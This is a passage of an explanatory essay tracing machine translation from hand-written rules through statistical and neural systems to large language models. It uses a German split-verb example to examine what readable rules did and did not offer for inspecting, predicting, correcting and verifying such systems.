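# Machine translation's move from rules to neural networks, and what it says about verifying neurosymbolic AI

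## How were translation machines built, and what would it mean to verify one?

Machine translation uses computers to turn text in one human language into text in another. Researchers at Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated it publicly in 1954, and engineers have since built translation systems in four main ways. Rule-based translation uses dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote, and most commercial systems still used this method in the mid-2000s. Statistical translation uses word and phrase correspondences that a program counts in texts people have already translated. IBM researchers began working on it in the late 1980s, and Google's online service used it from about 2007 to 2016. Neural translation, which became practical between 2013 and 2016, uses a neural network trained end to end on the same sort of texts. Since about 2020, users have also been able to get translations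 from large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind today's chatbots.

A person can read the dictionary entries and grammar rules in older translation systems. The field replaced those systems with neural networks, which translate much better but contain millions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. Its advocates hope that people could check the explicit part of an advanced system, and that this would make the whole system easier to verify and to align with what its makers or users intend. Machine translation provides some evidence of how useful readable rules are, because it used explicit rules, largely dropped them, and at times combined them with learned parts.

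### A verb in two pieces

The German question *Warum hörte Herr Muschler mit dem Streichen auf?* ("Why did Mr Muschler stop painting?") shows how the designs differ. The verb is *aufhören*, "to stop". In a main clause it splits, with *hörte* near the front and the particle *auf* at the end, here five words apart. On its own, *hörte* means "heard" or "listened", and *auf* often means "on".

*A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule-Based, Phrase-Based, and Neural MT Engines* (Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues, 2017) tested several systems on the question as part of a larger set of test sentences. The systems included two versions of Google Translate from the same year, one from before Google's switch to a neural network and one from after, and Lucy, a commercial rule-based product.

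| System | Kind | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, February 2016 | phrase-based statistical | Why heard Mr Muschler on with the strike? |
| Google Translate, November 2016 | neural | Why did Mr. Muschler stop the strike? |
| Lucy | rule-based | Why did Mr Muschler stop with the strike? |

None of these is right. The older Google system missed the verb, the other two translated it correctly, and all three turned the painting into a strike. (The verb *streichen* can mean to paint, to stroke or to cross out. "Strike" may come from the last of these.)

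### Rule-based translation

METAL, a system from the University of Texas, is a well-documented example of rule-based translation. Siemens paid for its development, and by 1985 its German grammar had more than 600 rules (Bennett and Slocum, 1985, *The LRC Machine Translation System*). Thurmair (1990) described the later commercial version in *METAL*, and later co-wrote a paper about Lucy's technology.

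The program first splits each word into its stem and endings and looks them up in a dictionary. In the analysis stage, it uses grammar rules to group these pieces into phrases and the phrases into a tree for the whole sentence. Several trees are usually possible, so it scores them and keeps the best. In the transfer stage, it uses a bilingual dictionary to replace German units with English ones and reshape the tree where the languages differ. In the generation stage, it puts the English words in order and adds their endings.

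Transfer can be quite elaborate. METAL translates the German sentence *es ist mir egal* (word for word, "it is to me equal") in steps that a linguist wrote and another linguist can read. Its dictionary pairs the adjective *egal* with the English verb "care" if the German sentence has a noun phrase in the dative case, here *mir* ("to me"). The program then makes that phrase the subject, moves the old subject into a phrase with "about", and reverses the negation, which gives "I do not care about it".

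A rule-based system needs a way to rejoin the two halves of a split verb. In *Separable Verbs in a Reusable Morphological Dictionary for German*, ten Hacken and Bopp (1998) gave a rule that joins a conjugated verb to a detachable particle later in the sentence, at the verb's position. *Hörte ... auf* becomes *aufhörte*, and the dictionary entry for "stop" applies. At Microsoft, Gamon and Reutter (1997), in *The Analysis of German Separable Prefix Verbs*, covered all such verbs with only one new grammar rule and small changes to old ones.

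The joining rule can wrongly attach an ordinary preposition to the verb, such as the *auf* in *Der Hund hört auf den Namen Wurzel* ("The dog answers to the name Wurzel"). Ten Hacken and Bopp therefore kept both readings and left the choice to whatever program used their dictionary.

Lucy's output looks like the work of such rules. The split verb is back together, and the English question has its "did". But *mit dem* is translated word for word as "with the", as if Lucy had no entry for turning the German "stop with" something into the English "stop doing" it.

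### Statistical translation

Most commercial developers had linguists define vocabularies and grammars. Google's research group instead fed the computer billions of words of text, some of it paired with human translations, as Och (2006) explained in *Statistical machine translation live*. By October 2007, the team had replaced the rule-based software Google had been getting from another company, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011).

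*Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) describes how phrase-based translation, the main form of statistical translation, works. A program matches the words in each sentence with the words in its translation, a step called word alignment. It then collects every pair of word sequences whose words match only each other, and counts how often each pair occurs. If the English "there is" appears in 100 of the collected pairs, and in 60 of them it is paired with the German *es gibt* (literally "it gives"), that pairing gets a probability of 0.6. The millions of pairs and their probabilities make up the phrase table.

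To translate a German sentence *f*, the program cuts it into phrases, swaps each for an English one from the table, possibly changes their order, and searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

p(f | e) × p(e) × ω^length(e)

The first factor combines the phrase probabilities with a factor for reordering. The second comes from a language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is to occur in English. In the 2003 system, the language model used sequences of three words. The constant ω, usually a little above 1, offsets a bias towards short output.

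A "phrase" here is just a run of neighbouring words, and Koehn and colleagues found that runs of up to three words already gave top performance. The run from *hörte* to *auf* is seven words long and includes an uncommon surname, so a phrase table is very unlikely to contain it. The program therefore has to translate the halves of the verb separately, as "heard" and "on". Google's production system was surely bigger than the 2003 model, but its output fits the same pattern. It moved "on" forward to follow "Muschler", but no reordering of "heard" and "on" yields "stop".

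Split German verbs cause trouble before any translation begins. In *Discontinuous Verb Phrases in Parsing and Machine Translation of English and German*, Loáiciga and Gulordava (2016) checked how a standard program aligned 59 of these verbs with their English translations. It got 22 right, and in another 22 it matched the particle with nothing. Such errors put bad entries into the table. For example, *anfangen* means "to start" and *fangen* means "to catch", so if the particle *an* drops out, the table pairs *fangen* with "start".

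### Neural networks and large language models

A neural system uses a network instead of a phrase table. The first half of the network, the encoder, turns the German words into lists of numbers. The second half, the decoder, produces the English one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, given the German sentence and the English so far. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, over very many sentence pairs, to make the human translations as probable as possible.

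The first versions, in 2013 and 2014, encoded the whole German sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Researchers then added attention, which recalculates how much weight to give each source word at every step of the translation. The transformer, a design from 2017 that relies on attention throughout, soon became the usual choice.

Attention lets the word after "Why did Mr. Muschler" depend on both *hörte* and *auf*, however far apart they are. This is presumably how Google's neural system arrived at "stop", though Burchardt and colleagues said only that it *could* have taken more of the sentence into account. Attention makes the connection possible but doesn't guarantee it. When they tried three neural systems from research groups on the same question, one produced "stop" and the other two produced "listen".

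Large language models are also neural networks, commonly transformers with only the decoder half. Developers train them to predict the next word in huge collections of text, mostly English, and then to follow instructions. This training doesn't require paired translations. The user types a request and the German sentence, perhaps with a sample translation or two, and the model continues the text in English. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already do this in 2020. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 213 million in the larger version of the original transformer. By 2023 the field's annual conference was testing several such models. For Mr Muschler, the practical difference may be that a user can include an earlier sentence about a ladder and a bucket of paint in the prompt, which could settle what *Streichen* means.

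### Seeing, predicting and correcting

People who can read a system may still be unable to foresee its mistakes or fix them, because these are separate properties. Inspectability is how well a person can find out, from the system itself, why it gave an output. Error predictability is how well a person can say beforehand which inputs the system will get wrong, and in what way. Correctability is how well a person can remove a known error without causing new ones. A regression is an output that was right before a change to the system and is wrong after it.

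METAL was about as inspectable as software gets. Thurmair described how a linguist could click on any point in the tree for a sentence, see where each grammatical feature had been set, and find out afterwards why a given rule had not applied. Yet Bennett and Slocum accepted "without question" a critic's claim that a system of this kind could not reliably mark its own probable errors, and they assumed that a human editor would have to check every sentence. Strictly, that claim is about the machine flagging its errors, not about people predicting them. But although each of the 600 rules was readable, the builders apparently could not reliably predict how the rules would act together on a new sentence, because if they had known which sentences would fail, they could have programmed the warning.

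It is also possible to predict where a system will tend to fail without inspecting it. In *Issues in Translating Verb-Particle Constructions from German to English*, Schottmüller and Nivre (2014) tested Google Translate, which was then statistical, without access to its internals. They wrote pairs of German sentences that differed only in the verb, one with a split verb and one with a simple verb of the same meaning. Google translated 86.4% of the simple verbs correctly and 59.3% of the split ones. Anyone who knows German grammar can use this result to predict where that system was weak, though only roughly, since it still translated most of the split verbs correctly.

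METAL's users could correct the finished English with a search-and-replace tool. One of Thurmair's examples changes "does not be" to "is not". An editor could add that correction without knowing which rule produced the error, and it would work on the output of any system, whether or not its internal workings were readable. The correction is safe because "does not be" is almost never good English. Replacing "strike" with "painting" would fix the sentence about Mr Muschler, but it would also introduce errors into reports of rail strikes.

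Changing the grammar was riskier. METAL's developers reran a set of benchmark texts after every change and printed all the differences, both improvements and deteriorations. Although they could read the rule they had just edited, they still had to run the texts to find the unwanted side effects.

### Specification and verification

A specification defines correct behaviour precisely enough to check a system against it. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof or, more weakly, by testing. The specification for a program that sorts lists is short. The output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. An engineer can prove that a sorting program does this for every possible list, while testing covers only the lists that someone tried.

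Burchardt and colleagues pointed out that translation developers cannot specify correct output as they can for tasks like parsing, where the expected result is more or less definite, and that checking a translation can be almost as hard as making one. Bennett and Slocum had met the same problem thirty years earlier. They counted a sentence as correct if professional editors changed nothing but its style. Their figures ranged from 45% to 85%, depending on the text and on whether the staff had already adjusted the system to it. They called such figures "virtually meaningless" and observed that users may differ in what they accept.

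Partial specifications are easier to write. One could require the English for Mr Muschler's question to express the idea of stopping. Burchardt and colleagues did roughly this when they marked each output on the verb alone. By that standard, Lucy and the neural Google system both pass, despite the mistranslation "strike". A system can fully meet a specification and still mistranslate, because the specification covers only what someone thought to write down.

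Rules make one kind of proof possible. An engineer could go through a rule-based system's grammar and dictionary and show that whenever the program joins *hörte* and *auf*, the English contains a form of "stop". The proof would hold for every possible sentence, but it would not show that the program was right to join the words. Joining them would be wrong in the sentence about the dog called Wurzel. No one has stated exactly when a German *auf* belongs to the verb, so the engineer would have no specification to check the program against.

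## Why did the field give up systems that people could read?

Developers gave up hand-written rules mainly because the rules were expensive to write and other methods eventually translated better. They measured cost and translation quality, but rarely asked how much it was worth to be able to read the system.

### The ALPAC report

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The agencies paying for it wanted advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

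The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One listed "the maritime piglets" among the laboratory animals. The Russian for guinea pig, *morskaya svinka*, literally means "sea piglet", so anyone who knows Russian can see where the phrase came from. Two others gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because *luk* can mean either.

Errors like these were easy to explain, but a human translator still had to correct them, a step called post-editing. Machine translation with post-editing cost the Air Force's translation unit about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged it $33. Another government service, which used freelance specialists, charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its text to be better. In a comprehension test on physics articles, people who read the raw machine output scored 29% lower than people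 who read a human translation. Post-editing narrowed the gap to 13%.

ALPAC recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science, but did not expect it to improve practical translation soon. In *ALPAC: The (In)famous Report* (1996), the historian John Hutchins judged that ALPAC's report virtually ended machine translation research in the United States for over a decade.

The 1966 ALPAC report didn't end rule-based translation. ALPAC had found it too poor and too expensive, but there was no working alternative at the time. SYSTRAN, a rule-based system from a company founded in 1968, went into service at the Air Force in 1970 and at the European Commission in 1976. Siemens later paid for METAL, another rule-based system.

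### Counting instead of writing

Rule-based translation takes more work with every language added. A system like METAL needs an analysis grammar for each source language, a generation grammar for each target language, and a transfer dictionary for each direction of translation. With *n* languages there are *n*(*n* − 1) directions, so nine languages have 72. The European Community's Eurotra project set out to cover those 72 directions with rules, and it ended in the early 1990s without a system ready for use.

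IBM's researchers avoided this work by using existing human translations. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and colleagues estimated word correspondences from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. They tested their program on 73 short French sentences and judged 48% of the results acceptable. Many linguists disliked the idea. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier IBM paper wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science."

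The US Defense Department's research agency then tested IBM's statistical system, Candide, against others. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger et al., 1994) reports the scores judges gave in 1993, on a scale from 0 to 1. Candide scored slightly higher than the rule-based SYSTRAN for the fluency of its English (0.58 to 0.54), but lower for adequacy, meaning how much of the French original's content survived (0.67 to 0.74). Candide's result was still remarkable, since SYSTRAN's developers had been adding to their dictionaries for about 25 years.

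The switch took a long time. IBM wound down its project in the mid-1990s, and other groups could not easily repeat the work until participants in a 1999 workshop at Johns Hopkins University rebuilt IBM's programs and released them for free. Google replaced the supplier of its rule-based system in 2007, 17 years after the IBM paper.

### Did the yardstick choose the winner?

ALPAC had complained that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation". In 2002 Papineni and colleagues, also at IBM, proposed an automatic measure in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references:

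BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. A repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. BP, the penalty for short output, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

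Suppose the reference translation of the German question about Mr Muschler is "Why did Mr Muschler stop painting?" The table scores two possible translations against it, counting the question mark as a word.

| Output | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did Mr Muschler stop the strike? | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.54 |
| What made Mr Muschler give up painting? | 4/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

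The first translation scores 0.54 despite being wrong, and the second is correct but scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over hundreds of sentences, often with several references each, so one such accident matters less. But a system that consistently words things differently from the reference translators will still lose points.

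*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) includes a count of the ways an output can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. If an output has *k* words and *b* of its two-word sequences match the reference, it can be cut into *k* − *b* pieces without breaking a match. Those pieces can go in any order, which gives (*k* − *b*)! versions that score at least as well. The "strike" sentence has 8 words and 4 matches, so it has 4! = 24 such versions, including "the ? strike Why did Mr Muschler stop". A 20-word sentence with 10 matches has more than 3.6 million.

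They also compared SYSTRAN with two statistical systems, using both BLEU and human judges. BLEU rated SYSTRAN much lower than the judges did. They concluded that researchers can use BLEU to compare similar systems or versions of one system, but should not use it to compare statistical systems with rule-based ones.

The bias probably has two causes. A phrase-based system assembles its output from pieces of human translations, often of the same kind of text as the test, so its wording tends to resemble the reference. Developers also tuned these systems to maximize their BLEU scores, using a method Och published in 2003. Developers of rule-based systems had no comparable way to tune a grammar of several hundred rules.

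By then BLEU was the usual measure in the US government's public evaluations. In the 2005 round, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 for Arabic to English, and SYSTRAN scored 0.11. BLEU may account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it. For English to German, however, human judges at the field's annual workshop still rated commercial rule-based systems among the best as late as 2009.

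BLEU therefore probably made the change faster and made rule-based translation look worse than it was. It also let statistical researchers test a new idea in minutes without paying anyone to read the output. But covering 72 translation directions by hand was expensive regardless of BLEU, and a company that wanted to offer dozens of languages had good reason to prefer statistical methods whatever metric it used.

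### The neural change

The next comparison, *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality* (Bentivogli et al., 2016), measured how much professional translators had to change each system's output. It used English talks that several systems had translated into German for a 2015 competition. One system was neural, and the others used phrase-based or closely related methods. The translators post-edited about 600 sentences from each system.

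The neural system's output needed 26% less editing than that of its best rival. It had 19% fewer errors in word endings, 17% fewer in word choice and 50% fewer in word order. Verb placement errors fell by 70%, which fits the earlier account of attention. The neural system lost quality faster than its rivals as sentences got longer, but it stayed ahead at every length tested.

Bentivogli and colleagues also remarked that the translation process had become less transparent than in phrase-based systems. They did not weigh that loss against the 26%. Their method didn't depend on transparency, because they studied only the systems' output.

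Google's researchers reported in 2016 that human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in their neural system's translations than in their phrase-based system's, though the test used isolated and fairly simple sentences. Google began switching to neural translation that autumn, about two years after the first papers on neural translation with attention. SYSTRAN, which had already added statistical components to its rules, announced neural systems in the same months. PROMT, another long-established rule-based company, was entering neural systems in the field's annual contest by 2019. SYSTRAN and PROMT had built up dictionaries and grammars over decades and had a strong commercial reason to keep using them, so their change of method is better evidence for neural translation than any single score.

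### Large language models take the lead

That contest is part of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Its organisers subtitled their 2023 results "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

By 2025 most entrants in the WMT shared task were using large language models, usually after further training on translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, leading in 14 language pairs, while human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025), an interpretation by one of the organisers, adds that the neural engines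 of Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below large language models on every task.

Measuring translation quality remained a problem. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human judges ranked it considerably lower.

The October 2026 contest, WMT26, continued the trend. Two sources rank the entries differently, but every system they place near the top whose design is public relies on large language models. *Best LLM for translation*, a page on the model-comparison website LLM Reference, lists average ranks of 4.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.8 for Qwen-MT-Lumen and 8.6 for GPT-5.5, apparently from the contest's new method of human scoring. Before the human results were out, Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used a language model to rank the entries. It put Lumen and GPT-5.5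 near the top, with average ranks of 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro well behind at 10.5.

One high-ranking entry shows how little of the old craft remains. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, wrote no rules and trained no network. They asked two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, to translate each text and then improve the result seven times. Gemini then compared the drafts in pairs, in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the one shown first, and they used the draft with the best record. The system covered all 23 directions in the contest, and Kim and colleagues' judge ranked it fourth among the machine systems.

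Developers still build specialised translation models, but the newest are language models too. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested many systems on the WMT26 test texts, with two language models scoring the translations from 0 to 100. The team's largest translation model got 85.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 89.5, while the commercial engine Microsoft Translator got 66.5. One of the two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also got the highest score of all when translating in its slower "thinking" mode, so small differences near the top mean little. But Microsoft's engine also scored far below the leaders under a different judge, built on an OpenAI model.

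The same team tested translation among 33 languages in every direction, and one model handled all 1,056 directions. Hand-written transfer rules would have needed a separate dictionary for each direction.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a general explanation for histories like this one in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later levels off. Then somebody overtakes them with a general method, based on search or learning, that keeps improving as computers get cheaper. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition, and he says that statistics and computation came to dominate all of language processing.

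Translation fits well. At each step from METAL to large language models, developers supplied less knowledge of particular languages and used more computing.

Sutton's argument doesn't fit machine translation perfectly. Statistical and neural translation also depended on a huge amount of human work, the texts that translators had already produced. Human ideas about language problems did not disappear either. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still put their ingenuity into designing networks. Attention is one example. But people stopped writing rules of German that someone could read.

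Kenneth Church, who had helped to bring statistics into language processing, worried about the change well before Sutton's essay. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he described the field as swinging every 20 years or so between empiricism, which relies on data, and rationalism, which relies on explicit theory. His generation had turned to data in the 1990s for practical reasons, because text was suddenly plentiful and simple methods could solve many easy problems. He feared that students no longer learned the old objections to those methods and would be unprepared when the easy problems ran out. He wanted them to read objectors such as Noam Chomsky and John Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC.

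Chomsky had argued that no model based on short runs of words can capture links between words that are far apart. The split verb in Mr Muschler's question is one such link, and phrase-based translation failed on it, so Church was right that the old criticism still applied. He suggested that the field might return to rationalism in the 2010s, but the improvement came from larger networks and even more data.

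Supporters of neurosymbolic AI draw a different conclusion from the same history. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that reliable reasoning requires explicit knowledge and operations on symbols as well as learning. He has pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combined neural networks with an explicit tree search. Sutton would presumably accept that description, because search is one of the two general methods he recommends. He and Marcus disagree about whether people should write the knowledge such a system uses.

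In *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (2020), d'Avila Garcez and Lamb put more weight on explanation and trust. *The Bitter Lesson* doesn't really address those concerns, because it is about which methods perform best. A readable part could be worth having even if it doesn't improve performance, or reduces it somewhat. The history of translation strongly supports Sutton on performance, but the comparisons that led the field to give up readable systems didn't test whether readability was worth some loss in performance.

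### Did anyone weigh inspectability?

ALPAC named quality, speed and cost as the crucial problems of translation. It did see a use for explicit grammars in science, where Pierce wanted linguists to use computers to state their theories in full so that they could check them against data. The Defense Department's judges scored fluency and adequacy, BLEU counts matching words, and Bentivogli and colleagues counted edits. None of these measures requires any knowledge of how the system works.

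The closest thing to an exception today is a separate track at WMT (2026) for models with fewer than 20 billion adjustable numbers, whose developers must publish those numbers so that other groups can build on them. Publishing them doesn't let anyone read the model the way METAL's linguists read a transfer rule, and the organisers don't ask for that. They do ask for control over the output. In 2026 they began testing whether systems follow instructions, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone, and they count a failure to do so as a translation error.

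Buyers could easily put a price on accuracy. A 26% cut in editing lowers a translation agency's wage bill, while a readable grammar saves money only if someone can use it to prevent or repair errors more cheaply. Buyers would make the same comparison for a neurosymbolic design that gave up some accuracy to be readable, and judging by translation's history, they would probably reject it unless a customer or regulator insisted on it. Translation may be an unusually hard market for readable systems, because most mistranslations take an editor a few seconds to fix and any bilingual person can spot them without examining how the system works. Buyers might choose differently where errors are dangerous or hard to notice.

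Buyers may also have ignored inspectability because it had done little for them. METAL's developers could read all of its rules but still expected a human editor to check every sentence.

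## What could people see inside each kind of system?

Lucy, the rule-based product, mistranslated Mr Muschler's painting as a strike, and its developers could presumably have traced the word "strike" to a particular dictionary entry. Google's neural system made the same mistake, but it has no dictionary entries. How much this difference matters depends on what people could learn by reading a rule-based system.

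### From an output back to a rule

The manual for Apertium, a free rule-based system first built for closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, shows how to trace an output. Eight programs work on the text in turn. Each passes its result on as plain text, so a developer can stop after any of them and read what it produced. The Catalan word *sabates* ("shoes") becomes the Spanish *zapatos* in these main steps:

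| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Analysis | *sabata*, noun, feminine, plural |
| Transfer | *zapato*, noun, masculine, plural |
| Generation | *zapatos* |

Developers can find the cause of an error the same way. In one of the manual's examples, the Catalan *adhesiu* ("sticker") comes out as "#pegatina", with labels for a masculine singular noun attached. The # means the generation program could not find that form in the Spanish dictionary. *Pegatina* is the right word, but it is feminine. The developer can look back one stage and see that the transfer program had already labelled it masculine. The bilingual entry paired the two nouns without specifying gender, so the Catalan word's gender carried over. Marking the Catalan noun as masculine and the Spanish noun as feminine in that entry fixes the error.

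Grammar rules leave a trail too. The transfer program has a trace mode that prints the number of each rule it applies and the words the rule matched, according to its documentation, Apertium (2006). (Under "Bugs", the same page has "Many... lurking in the dark and waiting for you!")

In *Statistical Post-Editing on SYSTRAN's Rule-Based Translation System*, Dugast, Senellart and Koehn (2007) wrote that it was easy to explain the system's translation of a specific sentence and to change the rule behind it. Two of the three worked for SYSTRAN, and outsiders could see less of the system. In *Error Analysis of SYSTRAN Output*, Knowles (1979) examined about 2,500 Russian sentences that SYSTRAN had translated into English. Knowles had never seen the Russian dictionaries or the analysis programs, "not for want of trying", and had to treat the system as a black box.

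Knowles could still explain many of the errors. One sentence about airports should have listed flight, service and residential zones, but SYSTRAN produced "flying, official and by a vein". The Russian *zhiloy* can be an adjective meaning "residential" or a form of the noun for "vein". Knowles concluded that the program had misidentified the word's grammatical class and therefore used the wrong dictionary entry. Working this out required knowing Russian and roughly the order in which SYSTRAN did things. But Knowles called such results inferences, and more than 200 difficult cases remained. Knowles had no access to SYSTRAN's diagnostic printout, in hexadecimal code, which would have "helped enormously" with them.

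### When rules meet

Anyone who learns Apertium's notation can read one of its grammar rules, but what the rule does depends on the other rules. The program goes through a sentence from left to right, applies the rule that matches the longest run of words, and uses each word only once. If two rules match runs of the same length, it uses whichever comes earlier in the file. Suppose one rule covers an article followed by a noun, and another covers a noun followed by an adjective. In the Spanish *el valle verde* ("the green valley"), the article-noun rule takes *el valle*. That leaves *verde* by itself, so the noun-adjective rule never applies, which nobody could tell from reading that rule alone.

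Sometimes the rules allow more than one translation. *Recent advances in Apertium* (Khanna, Washington and colleagues, 2021) discusses the Spanish sentence *Encontré el pastel muy bueno*, which could in principle mean "I found the cake very good" or "I found the very good cake". Different sets of rules produce the two versions. An experimental program chooses between them using numerical weights, which it learns by checking how probable the resulting English sentences are. A developer can still read every rule, but the choice between the two sets depends on those weights.

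No released system included that program at the time. But Apertium has relied on learned choices from early on. The Catalan word *casa* can be a noun ("house") or either of two forms of the verb *casar* ("to marry"), and Apertium usually makes such choices with a statistical model of which kinds of words tend to follow each other. A trace shows which reading the model chose but doesn't give a grammatical reason for it.

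Large commercial systems had many more interactions to check. Dugast and colleagues put SYSTRAN's resources at 100,000 to 800,000 entries for each language or language pair, including rules for choosing between meanings. Even 100,000 entries make about 5 billion pairs, which would take a person almost 160 years to check at one pair per second. Most pairs never affect each other, but a sentence can also combine three or ten entries that nobody has considered together.

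Scott (2001), in *The Logos Model*, called the resulting difficulty "cognitive complexity". Scott was the chief architect of Logos, a commercial system that began in 1970 with the translation of US military manuals into Vietnamese. Typically, a developer adds logic to decide whether an English word is a noun or a verb in one context, and the new logic causes errors in another. The developer refines it, and the refinement breaks something unrelated that used to work. After enough of these changes, the logic can become "virtually unmanageable".

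Scott was promoting a design that was supposed to avoid the problem, which is a reason for some caution. But Dugast and colleagues, who worked with a different system, also considered it impossible to guarantee that a change would cause no regressions. People could read any individual entry in these systems, but nobody had written down the combined effect of all the entries for them to read.

### What a label shows

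Readable symbols can also mislead people through their names, however few symbols there are. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics". Paine's blog post *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2009), named after McDermott's paper, explains that these names describe what a programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes the central passage, in which McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

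Scott illustrates the thinking behind Logos with the sentence "John took the things from the kitchen table". The word "kitchen" shows that "table" is a piece of furniture, so "table" gets the label "support surface". Next to a support surface, "from" means "off of", and "take" together with "off of" means "remove". The steps are easy to follow, and the program seems to contain some knowledge about tables.

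If the developers replaced "support surface" with G0034 everywhere in the dictionary and the rules, the program would translate exactly as before. A human reader can learn from the original label what the developers had in mind, but may then assume too much. For example, the reader would expect the rule to work for a windowsill, but it will work only if somebody gave "windowsill" the same label.

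Labels can still be useful, but a name alone is no evidence of how the system uses the label. Apertium's label "feminine" is quite trustworthy because the agreement rules use it to choose matching articles. A developer can establish that by following the symbol through the rules, and could do the same, more tediously, if its name were G0034.

### What a phrase table shows

Phrase-based systems soon moved from the formula of 2003 to a more general one, the log-linear model. It scores each candidate translation *e* of a German sentence *f* like this:

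score(e) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₙhₙ(e, f)

Each *h* is a feature, a number that measures one property of the candidate translation, and each λ is the weight of that feature. The 2003 formula is a special case. Taking its logarithm turns the product of its factors into a sum, so the phrase probabilities and the language model become features with a weight of 1, and log ω becomes the weight for length.

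Suppose a program has translated most of Mr Muschler's question and must choose between "the strike" and "painting" at the end. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Feature | Weight | "the strike" | "painting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of phrase probability (0.2 and 0.4) | 1.0 | −1.61 | −0.92 |
| Log of language model probability (0.01 and 0.002) | 0.5 | −4.61 | −6.21 |
| Number of words | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
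| **Weighted sum** | | **−3.71** | **−3.92** |

"The strike" wins, and an engineer can see exactly why. The phrase table gave "painting" twice the probability of "the strike", but the language model gave "the strike" five times the probability of "painting" in that position, which outweighed the phrase table. If the engineer lowers the language model's weight from 0.5 to 0.2, "the strike" scores −2.33 and "painting" wins with −2.06.

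Each entry in the phrase table comes from particular sentence pairs. Anyone who has the training texts can look up those pairs and may find, say, that a word alignment error produced the entry. The engineer can also check whether the program gave a better translation a lower score or never scored it, since the program drops unpromising partial translations early to save time. In these respects a statistical system is as traceable as Apertium.

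But the trace ends in numbers that nobody chose for a linguistic reason. The probability of 0.4 would typically come from counting, and the language model's weight of 0.5 from a tuning program that tried to raise the BLEU score on some sample texts. The only explanation an engineer could find for that weight is that it worked better than the other values the program tried. METAL's rule for *es ist mir egal*, by contrast, had a grammatical reason that another linguist could accept or dispute.

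### Attention as an explanation

Engineers can also record every number that a neural network computes while translating a sentence, but most of them have no obvious meaning. Bentivogli and colleagues remarked on the loss of transparency, but attention seemed to be the exception.

When the decoder is about to produce the English word at position *i*, it computes a weight αᵢⱼ for every German word *j*. The weights add up to 1. The decoder then works with the weighted sum

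cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢₙhₙ

where hⱼ is the list of numbers that the encoder has produced for word *j*. (These *h*s have nothing to do with the features of the log-linear model.)

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention and showed the attention weights as grids, with English words along one side and French words along the other. The bright squares mostly run down the diagonal and change direction where French reverses the word order, as it does for "European Economic Area". Because the grids look like word alignments, it was natural to read a bright square as proof that the French word came from the English one.

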